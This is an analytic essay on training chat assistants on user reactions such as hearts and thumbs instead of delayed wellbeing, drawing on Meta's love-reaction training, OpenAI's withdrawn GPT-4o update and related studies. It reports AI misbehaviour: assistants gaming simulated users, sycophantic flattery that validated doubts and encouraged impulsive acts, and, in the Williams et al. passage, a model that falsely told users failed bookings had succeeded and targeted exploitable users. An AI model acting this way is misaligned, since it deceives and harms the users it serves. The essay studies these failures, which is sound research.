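Training can exploit a simulator's faults, just as it can exploit errors in a surrogate. *LOGIGEN* (2026) calls this "user-simulator hacking". An assistant trained with a very predictable simulated user earned higher rewards than one trained with a more varied user, but became worse at the actual task.

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, measured the same problem with real people. They trained one assistant with a language model instructed to act as a user, and another with a model fine-tuned on real users' messages. The first assistant's score with its own simulated user rose from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100. But when 283 people compared assistants on writing tasks, they preferred the first assistant to the untrained version only 50.6% of the time, no better than chance,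 and the second 58.1% of the time. In simulated conversations, the gap between assistants trained with the two kinds of user grew as conversations got longer, which is a bad sign for simulations of whole months.

Short simulations can still help. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) rewarded each reply based on a simulation of the next few turns of the conversation. In a study with 201 people, this raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time they spent by 10.4%. The simulator only had to predict the rest of a writing task, not people's lives afterwards.

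Simulated users are also too easy to please. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people who used a customer-service assistant. The simulated users were more cooperative and gave higher ratings than the real ones, and more capable models were not reliably more realistic. This is a particular problem for training on regret, because the assistant gets little warning that its advice will disappoint real users if the simulated ones rarely complain.

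### Simulating months instead of minutes

Several projects in 2026 simulated people over longer periods. *LifeSim* (2026) simulates users' intentions and life events to test assistants in 1,200 scenarios. *E2Sim* (Gong, Yin and colleagues, 2026) simulates sixty days of work and home life, with some consequences arriving days after the actions that caused them. The simulated people kept choosing good outcomes, even when instructed to consider setbacks, so the researchers had the program generate several outcomes, from good to bad, and pick one at random. This makes the simulated life less rosy, but giving each outcome an equal chance isn't realistic. If a call to an old friend goes well nine times in ten, a simulator that treats good and bad calls as equally likely will undervalue the advice to call. Gong and colleagues tested whether the simulated events formed a coherent story, but not whether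 they matched real lives.

Simulated people still behave quite differently from real ones. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation*, gave language models the histories of 200 Kuaishou users over three months and asked them to predict what each person did next. The best model scored 44.6, compared with 56.1 for human annotators. The simulated users were too active, too positive and too similar to one another. In *Measuring the Behavioral Fidelity of Long-Horizon Human Activity Simulations* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026), simulated office days could match a group's overall behaviour while getting individuals wrong, which is a problem for training an assistant that advises individuals.

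Forecasting a person's distress is a more modest goal. *A Comparative Study of Traditional Machine Learning* (2026) uses a week of smartphone data to predict how severe someone's anxiety and depression symptoms will be a week later, and finds early forecasts feasible. Such a forecast could identify people who are likely to get worse, but it doesn't show which reply would help them, because the people in the data weren't randomly assigned different replies.

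### Calibrating the simulator with real follow-ups

A developer could first test a simulator on finished randomised trials that were not in its training data. For the British trial, a good simulator should predict almost no difference in emotional health between users of warm and cold chatbots. For the trial of sycophantic chatbots, it should predict that flattery leaves people less satisfied with their social lives. If simulated effects are usually five times too large, the developer can divide them by five, but this correction doesn't help if the simulator ranks the options in the wrong order.

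The developer could then randomly assign real users to versions of the chatbot with different habits, survey them a month later, and refit the simulator to their answers. This can check the effects of habits, but the effects of single replies are far too small to detect. The developer would have to assume that if the simulator predicts the effects of habits correctly, it also does so for individual replies.

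Follow-ups also miss many people. In *Living with AI Companions*, only 439 of 1,182 users answered a second survey about a year after the first. A simulator fitted to those 439 would learn little about the rest.

The calibration also goes out of date. Suh and colleagues point out that a simulator must stay realistic as training changes the assistant, and suggest retraining the simulator repeatedly. For wellbeing, each round of retraining would need new questionnaires from people who had used the new assistant for a month. The developer could train the assistant on thousands of simulated months in the meantime, but would learn only afterwards whether the simulator had still been accurate.

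## Chat assistants trained on reactions: Meta's love reactions and OpenAI's GPT-4o update

Some users of popular chat assistants already mark replies with hearts or thumbs. Companies can use these reactions as a reward that is easier to obtain than monthly questionnaires or simulated hindsight. In 2025, Meta described how it had trained a chatbot on heart reactions, and OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update that it had trained partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

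A company that says it "optimises" for a measure may use it as a reward in training, where it shapes individual replies. The company may instead use the measure to decide whether to release a finished model, or only monitor it after release.

### Why Meta chose the heart

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes training for the Meta AI chatbot. Users can press and hold a reply to give it a heart, called a love reaction. Developers usually train chatbots on the judgements of paid annotators who follow written guidelines, but the Meta team argued that annotators' preferences may differ from those of ordinary users.

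Han and colleagues looked for a signal that was plentiful, correlated with long-term satisfaction, and clearly positive or negative. Besides love reactions, the possible signals were thumbs up or down, whether the user continued the conversation, the mood of their next message, and whether they came back the next day. Only the last is a delayed outcome. Han and colleagues warn that signals can be much harder to model if they are very long-term, such as retention, or have little to do with particular replies.

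To check the link with long-term satisfaction, the researchers studied which new users were still active in their second week. They used logistic regression to predict the odds of staying (the probability of staying divided by the probability of leaving), controlling for first-day activity such as the number of messages sent. A 10-percentage-point increase in the share of first-day replies a user marked with a heart was associated with 8% higher odds of staying. The same increase in the share of thumbs-up replies was associated with 5% higher odds, and in the share of thumbs-down replies with 7% lower odds.

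This is weak evidence for using hearts as a reward, because people who send them on their first day may be unusually enthusiastic about the app and likely to keep using it regardless of its replies.

Even if the link were entirely causal, the benefit would be tiny. Users give hearts to only about 0.1% of replies, and Meta's strongest training raised that rate by 28%, or 0.028 percentage points. The odds of staying would then be multiplied by:

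$$1.08^{\,0.028/10} \approx 1.0002$$

If half of new users normally stay, that would raise the share from 50% to about 50.005%. By Lehr's rule, detecting that increase would take about 1.4 billion people per group. The training could also have affected retention in other ways, but Han and colleagues give no retention results for their live test.

### Turning hearts into a reward

Meta trained a reward model on a million past replies to predict the probability that a user would react to a reply with a heart. The researchers included extra replies with hearts so that these made up 10% of the data. They labelled all replies without a heart as negative examples, although many people who like a reply never react to it.

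In pairs where only one reply had a love reaction, the reward model scored that reply higher 85% of the time. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, none trained directly on love reactions, its average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in love reactions in live tests. But it was poor at distinguishing factual replies from false ones, and it sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals, because users rarely give refusals a love reaction.

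The researchers therefore combined it with two other reward models, which scored helpfulness and safety. Each had its own set of prompts. For each prompt, the chatbot wrote four replies, and training made the highest-scoring one more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the original chatbot. Helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3 in all three versions. Love had a weight of 0 in the baseline version, 0.1 in the moderate version and 0.3 in the aggressive one.

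Meta then randomly assigned users to the three versions, each of which answered at least a million prompts:

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in love reactions | (comparison group) | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe replies to prompts designed to provoke them | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

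The 28% increase is convincing, but the 9.7% increase is less certain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.7% to 18.7%, and the calculation treats every prompt as independent. Some people send many hearts and others none, so the true uncertainty is larger. If accounting for these differences raised the variance by even a fifth, the 9.7% increase would no longer be statistically significant.

The helpfulness scores are easier to interpret as comparisons. The helpfulness model learned from pairs of replies, using a formula that turns the difference between two scores into a probability that annotators would prefer one reply:

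$$P(\text{baseline preferred}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(1.53-1.28)}} \approx 0.56$$

The reward model therefore predicts that annotators would prefer a typical baseline reply to one from the aggressive version about 56% of the time, and to one from the moderate version about 52% of the time. These losses are modest, but they are a reward model's estimates rather than results from people comparing the final versions.

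### A chatbot that says goodbye

Training on love reactions made the chatbot's replies more cheerful, with more exclamation marks, but about the same length. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. Both versions trained this way also asked about half as many questions at the end of their replies.

The strangest change was that the chatbot tended to end conversations. In one example, it replied to a user's greeting by saying that it had been nice chatting and wishing them a wonderful day. The aggressive version answered a series of meaningless messages with repeated goodbyes.

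Han and colleagues trace this to how people use hearts. Users often send one to close a conversation warmly, and in the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. A heart at the end may express thanks for earlier advice, but it is recorded as a reaction to the farewell. This credit-assignment error occurred even though the reaction came almost immediately.

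The farewells account for little of the increase in love reactions. If the added farewells earned love reactions at the old rate, raising their share from 0.72% to 2.8% would increase love reactions by only about 2%. Most of the 28% increase must have come from other changes, probably the warmer tone. It is much harder for a developer to tell whether extra warmth is good for users than to notice that a chatbot keeps saying goodbye.

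The researchers limited the problem by giving predicted love reactions a smaller weight. They also suggested rewarding them only when a reply scores well for helpfulness, which should rule out most pointless goodbyes. This would not correct a fault that the helpfulness model also has, such as scoring replies higher when they agree with the user.

### Predicted reactions in Meta's character chatbots

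A separate Meta team was more cautious about rewarding reactions. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes the model behind AI characters that people talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta released eight versions of the model between August 2024 and April 2025, with the stated aim of increasing engagement.

The team trained models to predict several reactions, including hearts, thumbs-up and whether the user would continue the conversation within ten minutes. They used only the continuation and thumbs-up predictions, and only to help choose examples for the chatbot to imitate. The main reward in reinforcement learning came from a model that predicted how engaging trained annotators would find a reply.

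Nie and colleagues judged predicted user reactions unsuitable as a direct reward because a chatbot could easily exploit them. Users often gave a thumbs-up to an answer but no reaction to the clarifying question before it, so a model trained on those reactions favored long answers over useful questions. A value function could in principle credit the question for the later thumbs-up, but the team trained the chatbot on one reply at a time.

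Thumbs-up reactions were also common at the end of conversations, where people and chatbots exchange thanks and compliments. Some kinds of conversation, such as romantic role-play and image requests, received far more positive reactions than others, so a reward model could predict reactions from the kind of conversation alone, regardless of the reply.

Even the annotator-based reward had limits. In tests on users' conversations, a reward model scored the twelfth version's replies above its predecessor's 70.7% of the time, well above the usual 50% to 65%. But in a week-long live test, the share of time periods in which people used the characters hardly changed, and the amount of use among active users fell by 2.9%. The team afterwards treated any rate above 65% as a warning that training had gone too far.

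The reward models also went out of date quickly. One trained on data up to late September 2024 agreed with annotators' choices in live chats 60.8% of the time on the latest batch from that period, but only 50.3% of the time, about chance, on the batch collected in October. Other differences between the batches may explain part of the drop. But if a model of immediate preferences can lose its accuracy in a month, a reward based on outcomes sixty days later would face a severe problem with data that changes over time.

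Use among active users was 10.6% higher when the team trained the same model on prompts from the latest version's conversations instead of older ones. Seven of the eight released versions increased engagement in week-long tests, by up to 19.4% among active users. The team used those tests to guide releases, not to reward replies directly. The tests measured how much people used the characters, but not whether they benefited.

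### OpenAI's April 2025 update

OpenAI's GPT-4o update shows what can happen when training and release tests both favour replies that users like. In April 2025, GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model, and OpenAI updated it every few months. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2, 2025), the model's reinforcement learning combined rewards for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The April update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memory of past conversations and included more recent data.

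Before release, the model generally did well in OpenAI's tests on fixed sets of prompts, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI also ran an A/B test with a small number of users, which tracked thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of replies, and patterns of use. These users seemed to like the model.

Some expert testers told OpenAI that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were worried about its tone and style. OpenAI went with the favourable numbers over the testers' judgement.

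The release began on Thursday, April 24, and reached all users the next day. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day.

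*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, adds details from interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. OpenAI had compared several candidates and called the winner HH internally. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too eager to continue conversations and to validate users. Three employees said this team had set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. In its own, milder account, OpenAI said its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy.

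### What OpenAI knew about the thumbs data

OpenAI published two explanations within a week, the second more tentative than the first. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, from April 29, says that the company "focused too much on short-term feedback" and did not fully consider how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. In the May account, OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and says that the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data "likely" amplified the shift towards agreement.

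In the May account, OpenAI suggests that the changes were harmless separately but weakened the main reward when combined. Suppose, for example, that the main reward scores an honest reply 0.10 higher than a flattering one, and two changes to the training each shift the comparison by 0.06 towards flattery. The honest reply still scores 0.04 higher with either change alone, so testing them separately would not reveal that the flattering reply scores 0.02 higher with both.

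OpenAI established that it had added the thumbs reward, that the updated model was more sycophantic, and that its tests had not prevented the release. It only suspected that the thumbs reward was a cause of the sycophancy. It also said that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, but it had no evidence of a broad effect.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries give a firmer account in the newspaper, reporting that OpenAI's teams examined what went into HH and concluded that they had given too much weight to conversations that users liked. But neither OpenAI nor the reporters describe training the same update without the thumbs reward and comparing the two models, which would be the most informative test. Meta made this kind of comparison when it varied only the weight on love reactions.

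The new reward may not explain all of the sycophancy. OpenAI went back to a version from March called GG, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. The thumbs reward introduced in April can't have caused sycophancy in a model released in March, although OpenAI's April account says the company already used thumbs data to shape its models in some way. The added reward probably made the problem worse, but how much worse is unknown.

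### People came back more often

Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users in the A/B test preferred HH's replies and were more likely to return to it daily. By then, the rate at which people came back each day or week had become an important measure at OpenAI.

Meta listed next-day return as one alternative to love reactions, but in OpenAI's case it would have favoured the same model as the thumbs ratings did. Replacing an immediate reaction with an outcome measured a day later would therefore probably not have prevented the mistake. Return rates after two or three months might not have favoured HH, since people in the British trial tired of warm chatbots, but OpenAI withdrew HH after a few days.

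Test users approved of the model, yet complaints began as soon as everyone had it. One likely reason is that average approval can rise even when a minority strongly objects. Another is that the complaints came from the most vocal users, who may not have been typical. The flattering style was also the most popular in the trial of sycophantic chatbots.

Rare harms are even harder to detect in a small test. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. These cases were not limited to the few days when HH was the default, and they don't show how much any particular reward contributed.

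After releasing its next main model, GPT-5, in August 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. By Lehr's rule, detecting a one-fifth increase in a rate that low takes about 600,000 people per group, even if the company classifies everyone correctly. A company testing a model on a small number of users can measure whether most of them like it long before it can detect such an increase.

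### What companies have said since

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to revise how it uses feedback "to heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". It did not say how or over what period it would measure satisfaction, or whether it would use the measurement as a training reward or as a test before release.

OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) says that the company cares more about whether people accomplish what they came for than about clicks or time spent. It says that OpenAI has changed how it uses feedback and is improving its measures of long-term usefulness. It also says that the company pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because returning shows that they found ChatGPT useful. HH is a counterexample, since people returned to it more often but OpenAI still judged it bad for them.

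In October 2025, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer new version wasn't connecting with users and linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. This company target isn't evidence that OpenAI used return visits as a reward in training, but it gave employees a reason to choose the model that people return to most.

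In a March 2026 explanation of its Model Spec, the published rules for how its models should behave, OpenAI said it intends to optimise replies for users' benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". This rules out some objectives in principle but leaves open how OpenAI distinguishes beneficial from non-beneficial time.

OpenAI came closest to a commitment based on delayed wellbeing with Sora, its app for making and sharing AI-generated videos. In *Sora 2*, Altman wrote that most users, looking back over six months, should feel that their lives were better than they would have been without the app. Otherwise OpenAI would make significant changes, and if those failed, it would close the service. OpenAI also said that it would periodically ask users about their wellbeing.

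The six-month delay is far longer than in any of the chatbot training methods, and the question is about people's lives rather than their use of the app. But users have to guess how they would have felt without Sora, which only a randomised comparison could show. People who quit because the app made them unhappy might not be counted as users. The app could also pass with a bare majority, even if it made 49% of users much worse off.

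The six-month test was a condition for keeping the product, not a reward signal for choosing videos. OpenAI's *The Sora feed philosophy* (2026) lists signals that the feed might use, including views, likes, comments, remixes and a user's ChatGPT history, but no measure of wellbeing. Sora has been unavailable since April 26, 2026, and OpenAI did not say in its notice whether users' answers influenced the closure.

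Neither OpenAI nor Meta says in these statements that it uses a delayed measure of wellbeing as a reward. Han and colleagues mention retention and trust only as signals to explore later, and OpenAI's wellbeing study with MIT was research on how people use ChatGPT. Companies publish only part of how they train their models, so this doesn't prove that nobody has tried it.

The measures they do describe follow a pattern, with longer delays going with broader decisions:

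| Measure | Typical delay | Described use |
|---|---|---|
| Hearts in Meta AI | Minutes | Reward in training |
| Thumbs in ChatGPT | Minutes | Reward in training, release decisions |
| Predicted continuation with Meta's characters | Up to 10 minutes | Choosing training examples |
| Use of Meta's characters | A week | Release decisions |
| Return visits to ChatGPT | A day to a month | Release decisions, monitoring |
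| Looking back on Sora | Six months | Keeping, changing or closing the product |

The sample-size calculations would predict this. The risk is that the fast measures determine what a model is like before anyone checks the slow ones. With HH, the only warning before release came from a few employees who talked to the model and thought something was wrong.

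## Why training moves toward approval

Meta and OpenAI included heart and thumbs reactions in the training reward and reserved slower measures for decisions about whole products. Commercial motives could explain that choice, but Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) also give a technical reason in *Position: We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being*. When people ask an assistant about relationships, habits or hard decisions, the benefit appears late and is hard to observe at scale. Training therefore uses plentiful substitutes, such as engagement and helpfulness. Anderson and colleagues call this a credit-assignment problem, in which optimisation "gravitates toward whatever signal is dense and available".

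Anderson and colleagues give the example of a user who keeps asking for reassurance about someone's ambiguous romantic signals. "They're probably just busy" may be a fair answer once, but repeating it for weeks can delay an honest look at the situation. Rating each reply separately will never penalise that repetition. The researchers propose that developers offer at least one opt-in mode trained for long-term wellbeing instead of approval of the next reply.

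Denton, Davani and colleagues at Google (2026) make a similar diagnosis in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*. They point out that long-term effects are hard to attribute to particular model behaviours because so much else happens in users' lives. Evidence of these effects usually arrives after developers have built the model, and rarely changes how they train the next one.

### How approval gets more influence

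"Credit assignment" describes only part of this difficulty, since an outcome can be late and noisy even when it depends on a single decision. The policy-gradient update also doesn't inherently favor clear signals over noisy ones. If the reward is the sum of a rating and a later wellbeing score, the average update reflects both, however noisy the wellbeing score is. The noise adds random errors to the updates, but these don't systematically push the model towards approval.

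Developers' choices give approval its advantage. For example, a developer who combines ratings and wellbeing scores into one reward may first divide each by its standard deviation (SD) so that neither dominates. Suppose a warmer reply raises the rating by 0.1 SD and the monthly wellbeing score by 0.00025 SD, the effect per reply used in the earlier sample-size calculations. The better rating then adds 400 times as much to the reward as the improvement in wellbeing. A developer who tests several finished models and keeps the one with the clearest improvement also selects mostly for approval, because improvements in approval are much easier to detect.

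### A developer who cares only about wellbeing

Even a developer with no interest in approval for its own sake would have reason to use it. Suppose each possible change to an assistant, such as asking a question before giving advice, has a true effect on approval and a true effect on wellbeing. Across all possible changes, the two effects have a correlation of 0.3, so changes that people like tend to be slightly better for them. (This number is an assumption, since nobody has published an estimate for a chat assistant.)

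The developer can only measure these effects with error. The reliability of a measurement is the share of its variance that comes from true differences between the changes. Suppose it is 0.95 for approval and 0.01 for wellbeing. Even a fairly large trial would give a figure that low for wellbeing. If the true effects on wellbeing are typically about 0.005 SD and the developer tests each change on 800 people per group, the standard error is 0.05 SD, ten times the typical effect, so only about 1% of the variance in the results comes from true differences.

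*Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments* (2023) defines the quality of an early measure as the correlation between its measured effect and the true late effect. This is the correlation between the true effects multiplied by the square root of the measure's reliability. The same calculation works for the wellbeing questionnaire, whose true effect is the one the developer wants:

$$\text{approval: } 0.3\times\sqrt{0.95}\approx 0.292 \qquad\qquad \text{wellbeing questionnaire: } 1\times\sqrt{0.01}=0.1$$

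In this example, thumbs-up ratings predict a change's effect on wellbeing better than the wellbeing questionnaire does. The developer can combine the two by regression. The two measured effects have a correlation of 0.292 × 0.1, or about 0.029, so the standardised weights in the best forecast are:

$$\beta_{\text{approval}}=\frac{0.292-0.1\times 0.029}{1-0.029^2}\approx 0.29 \qquad\qquad \beta_{\text{wellbeing}}=\frac{0.1-0.292\times 0.029}{1-0.029^2}\approx 0.09$$

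The developer should therefore give approval about three times as much weight as measured wellbeing. Adding the questionnaire raises the forecast's correlation with the true effect only from 0.29 to 0.31.

With enough data on later wellbeing, wellbeing gets more weight than approval. The two weights are equal at about 7,500 people per group for each change. With 80,000 per group, half of the variance in measured wellbeing reflects real differences, and the weights are 0.15 for approval and 0.68 for wellbeing. A large service can collect that much data for a few dozen habits, but not for individual replies.

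### Strong selection

If the developer uses the best forecast to choose one of 100 possible changes, the chosen change's effect on approval is, on average, 2.3 standard deviations above that of a typical change, and its effect on wellbeing is 0.8 above. If the developer could choose by the true effects on wellbeing, the figures would be 0.75 for approval and 2.5 for wellbeing. About one in five of the changes chosen by forecast would make wellbeing worse.

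This result assumes that the correlation of 0.3 also holds among the most popular changes, which may be false. Suppose 98% of changes are ordinary, with a correlation of 0.45 between their two effects. The other 2% are forms of flattery, which on average score 3 standard deviations higher on approval and 2 lower on wellbeing. Across all changes, the correlation is still about 0.3. Even with perfect measurements of approval, the outcome then depends on how strictly the developer selects:

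| Changes the developer keeps | Share that are flattery | Average effect on wellbeing |
|---|---|---|
| The more popular half | 4% | +0.27 |
| The most popular 1% | 91% | −1.3 |

Mild selection for approval improves wellbeing, but strong selection, such as reinforcement learning, reduces it. A developer who checked the correlation between approval and wellbeing on ordinary changes would see no sign of this reduction.

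### When the correlation is negative or unknown

If the correlation is −0.3 instead of 0.3, approval is just as informative, but its weight becomes −0.29, so the developer should treat high approval as a mild warning. A developer who wrongly assumed a correlation of 0.3 and chose what looked like the best of 100 changes would lower wellbeing by about 0.6 standard deviations. If 0.3 and −0.3 seem equally likely, the developer should give approval no weight and use only the noisy questionnaire.

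The developer therefore needs to know at least the sign of the correlation. Finding the sign takes far less data on delayed outcomes than rewarding individual replies does, because every experiment helps estimate the same correlation. Suppose a service tests 200 habits, twenty in each of ten separate groups of users, and gives every user a random combination of their group's habits. With about 140,000 users per group, or 1.4 million in all, it has roughly an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3. Learning the effect of just one typical habit from rewards for individual replies would take about 250 million people.

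*Learning the Covariance of Treatment Effects Across Many Weak Experiments* (2024) shows that analysts can estimate such relationships reliably using only the summary results of many experiments, even if each experiment is very noisy. They have to separate true effects from shared errors, because people having a good month may rate both the assistant and their lives more highly. A single average would also miss the small group of flattering changes in the table, so the developer would need separate estimates for different kinds of change.

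### Advice that people rate highly

Several studies have found cases where approval and benefit diverge. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 language models endorsed users' past or planned actions 49% more often than people did. The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants.

In the most realistic of the three experiments, 800 people each discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. On seven-point scales, people with the endorsing chatbot felt about one point more in the right and were half a point less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the replies half a point higher for quality and were more inclined to use the chatbot again. Across all three experiments, people rated sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher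 for quality and were 10% to 28% less willing to repair the relationship after receiving them.

This is strong evidence that people can prefer advice that makes them less willing to apologise. It is weaker evidence about wellbeing, because the researchers measured intentions right after the conversation, and some participants may have had nothing to apologise for. The experiments also didn't include a neutral chatbot, so part of the difference may come from people's dislike of criticism. That dislike can't explain the lower social satisfaction that Ibrahim and colleagues found, because they compared the sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one. People who preferred the sycophantic style did so because it made them feel understood, not because they thought its advice was better.

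Anthropic has looked for a similar pattern in real ratings. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, classified more than 500,000 Claude conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's own value judgements, or lead the user to act against their values. In one common example, the assistant wrote every message that someone sent to a romantic partner. In a separate sample of 1.5 million conversations, the most common type of severe case appeared in fewer than one in a thousand.

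Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of these harms got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. But when there were signs that the harm had already happened, ratings were well below average if users had acted against their values or adopted someone else's judgement. Many of these users expressed regret. The researchers describe users saying "it wasn't me" about texts the assistant had drafted. Ratings stayed above average if users had come to believe something false.

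These results suggest that asking users for ratings later would correct some errors but not others. People can regret a message once they see its effects, but someone who still believes a false story has no reason to lower their rating. The evidence is observational, and the researchers could not see how the same users would have rated different replies. They also found signs of harm only when users mentioned it in the same conversation, so the figures leave out people who regretted something but didn't say so.

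In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained a small open model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. Within a few rounds, the model was telling users that failed bookings had succeeded and encouraging those who wanted to take drugs.

In one version, only 2% of the simulated users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise them from hints about their personality, and behaved well with everyone else. Average approval could therefore track benefit for 98% of users while the model still learned to exploit the rest. The researchers designed the simulated users to reward bad behaviour, so the experiment shows that training can exploit such ratings but doesn't measure how common they are. OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update is the closest public case with real users, though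 OpenAI never isolated the effect of the reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

### Money, convenience and raters' tastes

Developers might favour approval even if wellbeing were easy to train on. Anderson and colleagues mention usage-based pricing and retention targets, which reward companies when people keep talking to their models. Cheng and colleagues argue that companies have little reason to curb sycophancy because it encourages people to use their products.

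Recommendation systems give some support to the commercial explanation. Spotify and Kuaishou trained on delayed outcomes, but those outcomes were listening and return visits. Denton and colleagues observe that recommender systems have mostly measured "long-term value" as retention or sustained engagement. However, return visits are also much easier to learn from than wellbeing, so training on them fits both explanations.

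The health apps make it easier to separate the effect of commercial pressure from the difficulty of learning from delayed outcomes. The university researchers behind HeartSteps and Oralytics wanted to improve long-term health and had no retention targets to meet, yet their algorithms also learned from results within minutes or hours. That difficulty can therefore push developers towards quick measures even without commercial pressure. These researchers didn't turn to approval, because a wristband and a toothbrush gave them quick measures of behaviour. A chat assistant already has a thumbs-up button but no sensor that detects whether someone handled a quarrel well.

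Approval is also cheaper to measure than wellbeing. Williams and colleagues note that users' ratings cost a company nothing. If each completed wellbeing questionnaire costs one dollar, detecting a single change of 0.005 SD costs about $1.3 million, mainly because wellbeing is so noisy. A rich company could pay that for a few important changes, but not for every habit of a language model.

Another explanation is that raters like agreement. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) tested this with factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies had the higher average score for roughly 30% to 40% of the questions.

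They also prove how training amplifies such a gap. In the simplest case, all agreeing replies have one score and all correcting replies have another. If $\Delta$ is the agreeing score minus the correcting score, and $\beta$ is the strength of the training, then:

$$\text{odds of agreeing after training} = \text{odds before} \times e^{\beta\Delta}$$

Suppose a model agrees with a false claim 20% of the time, and agreement scores 0.5 higher than disagreement. Training raises the agreement rate to 29% with $\beta = 1$ and to 65% with $\beta = 4$. If agreement instead scores 0.5 lower, training with $\beta = 4$ reduces the rate to about 3%. Shapira and colleagues found the same pattern when they picked the highest-scoring of several replies. Stronger selection increased sycophancy on questions where the reward model favoured agreement and reduced it on the others.

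The researchers knew the right answers in advance, so delay plays no part in this result. The difficulty of learning from late outcomes therefore can't be the only cause of sycophancy. Checking that raters agree with each other may not remove the bias, because people who work under the same conditions may share the same bias, as *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out. In the theoretical model of *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (2026), sycophancy arises even when nobody rewards agreement, because people check a report less carefully when it confirms what they already believe.

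Late outcomes matter because they could reveal when raters have favoured a bad answer. If a developer notices that raters favour a wrong answer to a factual question, they can look up the right one and correct the reward. But evidence about whether marriage advice was good appears months later, if at all, so a bias in the ratings can persist through many rounds of training.

### How often approval tracks benefit

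Approval is often a good guide. People who ask for working code or a summary can usually judge the result at once, and Anderson and colleagues accept immediate preference as a reasonable goal for such tasks. Even on the misleading questions that Shapira and colleagues chose, the reward models scored correction higher in most cases.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) challenges the drift argument more directly. It finds that talking to an AI improved people's accuracy on average when a question had a right answer, and brought their choices closer together. It also finds little evidence that market forces or users' choices push AI towards more harmful sycophancy. It cautions that results may differ on topics closer to people's identities, such as politics or conflicts between groups.

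The correlation between approval and benefit probably depends on what a developer changes. It is likely to be high for competence, since people like correct code and benefit from it. It may be close to zero for tone, as the British trial of warm and cold chatbots suggests. It may be negative for flattery and for claims users can't check, as it seems to have been for Liang and colleagues' shopping assistants.

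As models improve, candidate replies may differ less in competence and more in tone and flattery. When every reply to a request for advice is accurate and well written, differences in ratings can depend only on how the replies make the user feel. A correlation between ratings and wellbeing that a developer estimated on earlier models would then be too high.

### Principles and expert judgement

Developers can use feedback other than thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings and monthly questionnaires. In Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, a model judges replies against written principles, and developers train on those judgements. Experts such as therapists or teachers can also score replies or write the criteria. According to Sharma and colleagues, developers now often train on material generated from written principles, although human feedback still plays a central role.

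These judgements arrive immediately, and a user's poor sleep can't affect them. If experts' scores have a reliability of 0.9 and a correlation of 0.5 with the true effects on wellbeing, their quality as a predictor is 0.47, compared with 0.29 for approval and 0.10 for the questionnaire. This is a good reason to doubt that training must drift towards approval. But the 0.5 is another assumption, and a developer can check it only with delayed outcomes.

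Expert judgement has a mixed record. OpenAI's testers were right to doubt the GPT-4o update, but the HeartSteps designers seem to have been wrong about how much app use mattered.

Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 prompts that invited the assistant to take over a user's judgement, generated 32 replies to each, and used the model to pick the best. Selecting more strongly for replies the model scored highly neither noticeably increased nor reduced the share that took over the user's judgement. The model therefore did not strongly favour such replies, as users' ratings had suggested it might, but it did not protect users from them either. The prompts were artificial, so the result may not hold for ordinary conversations.

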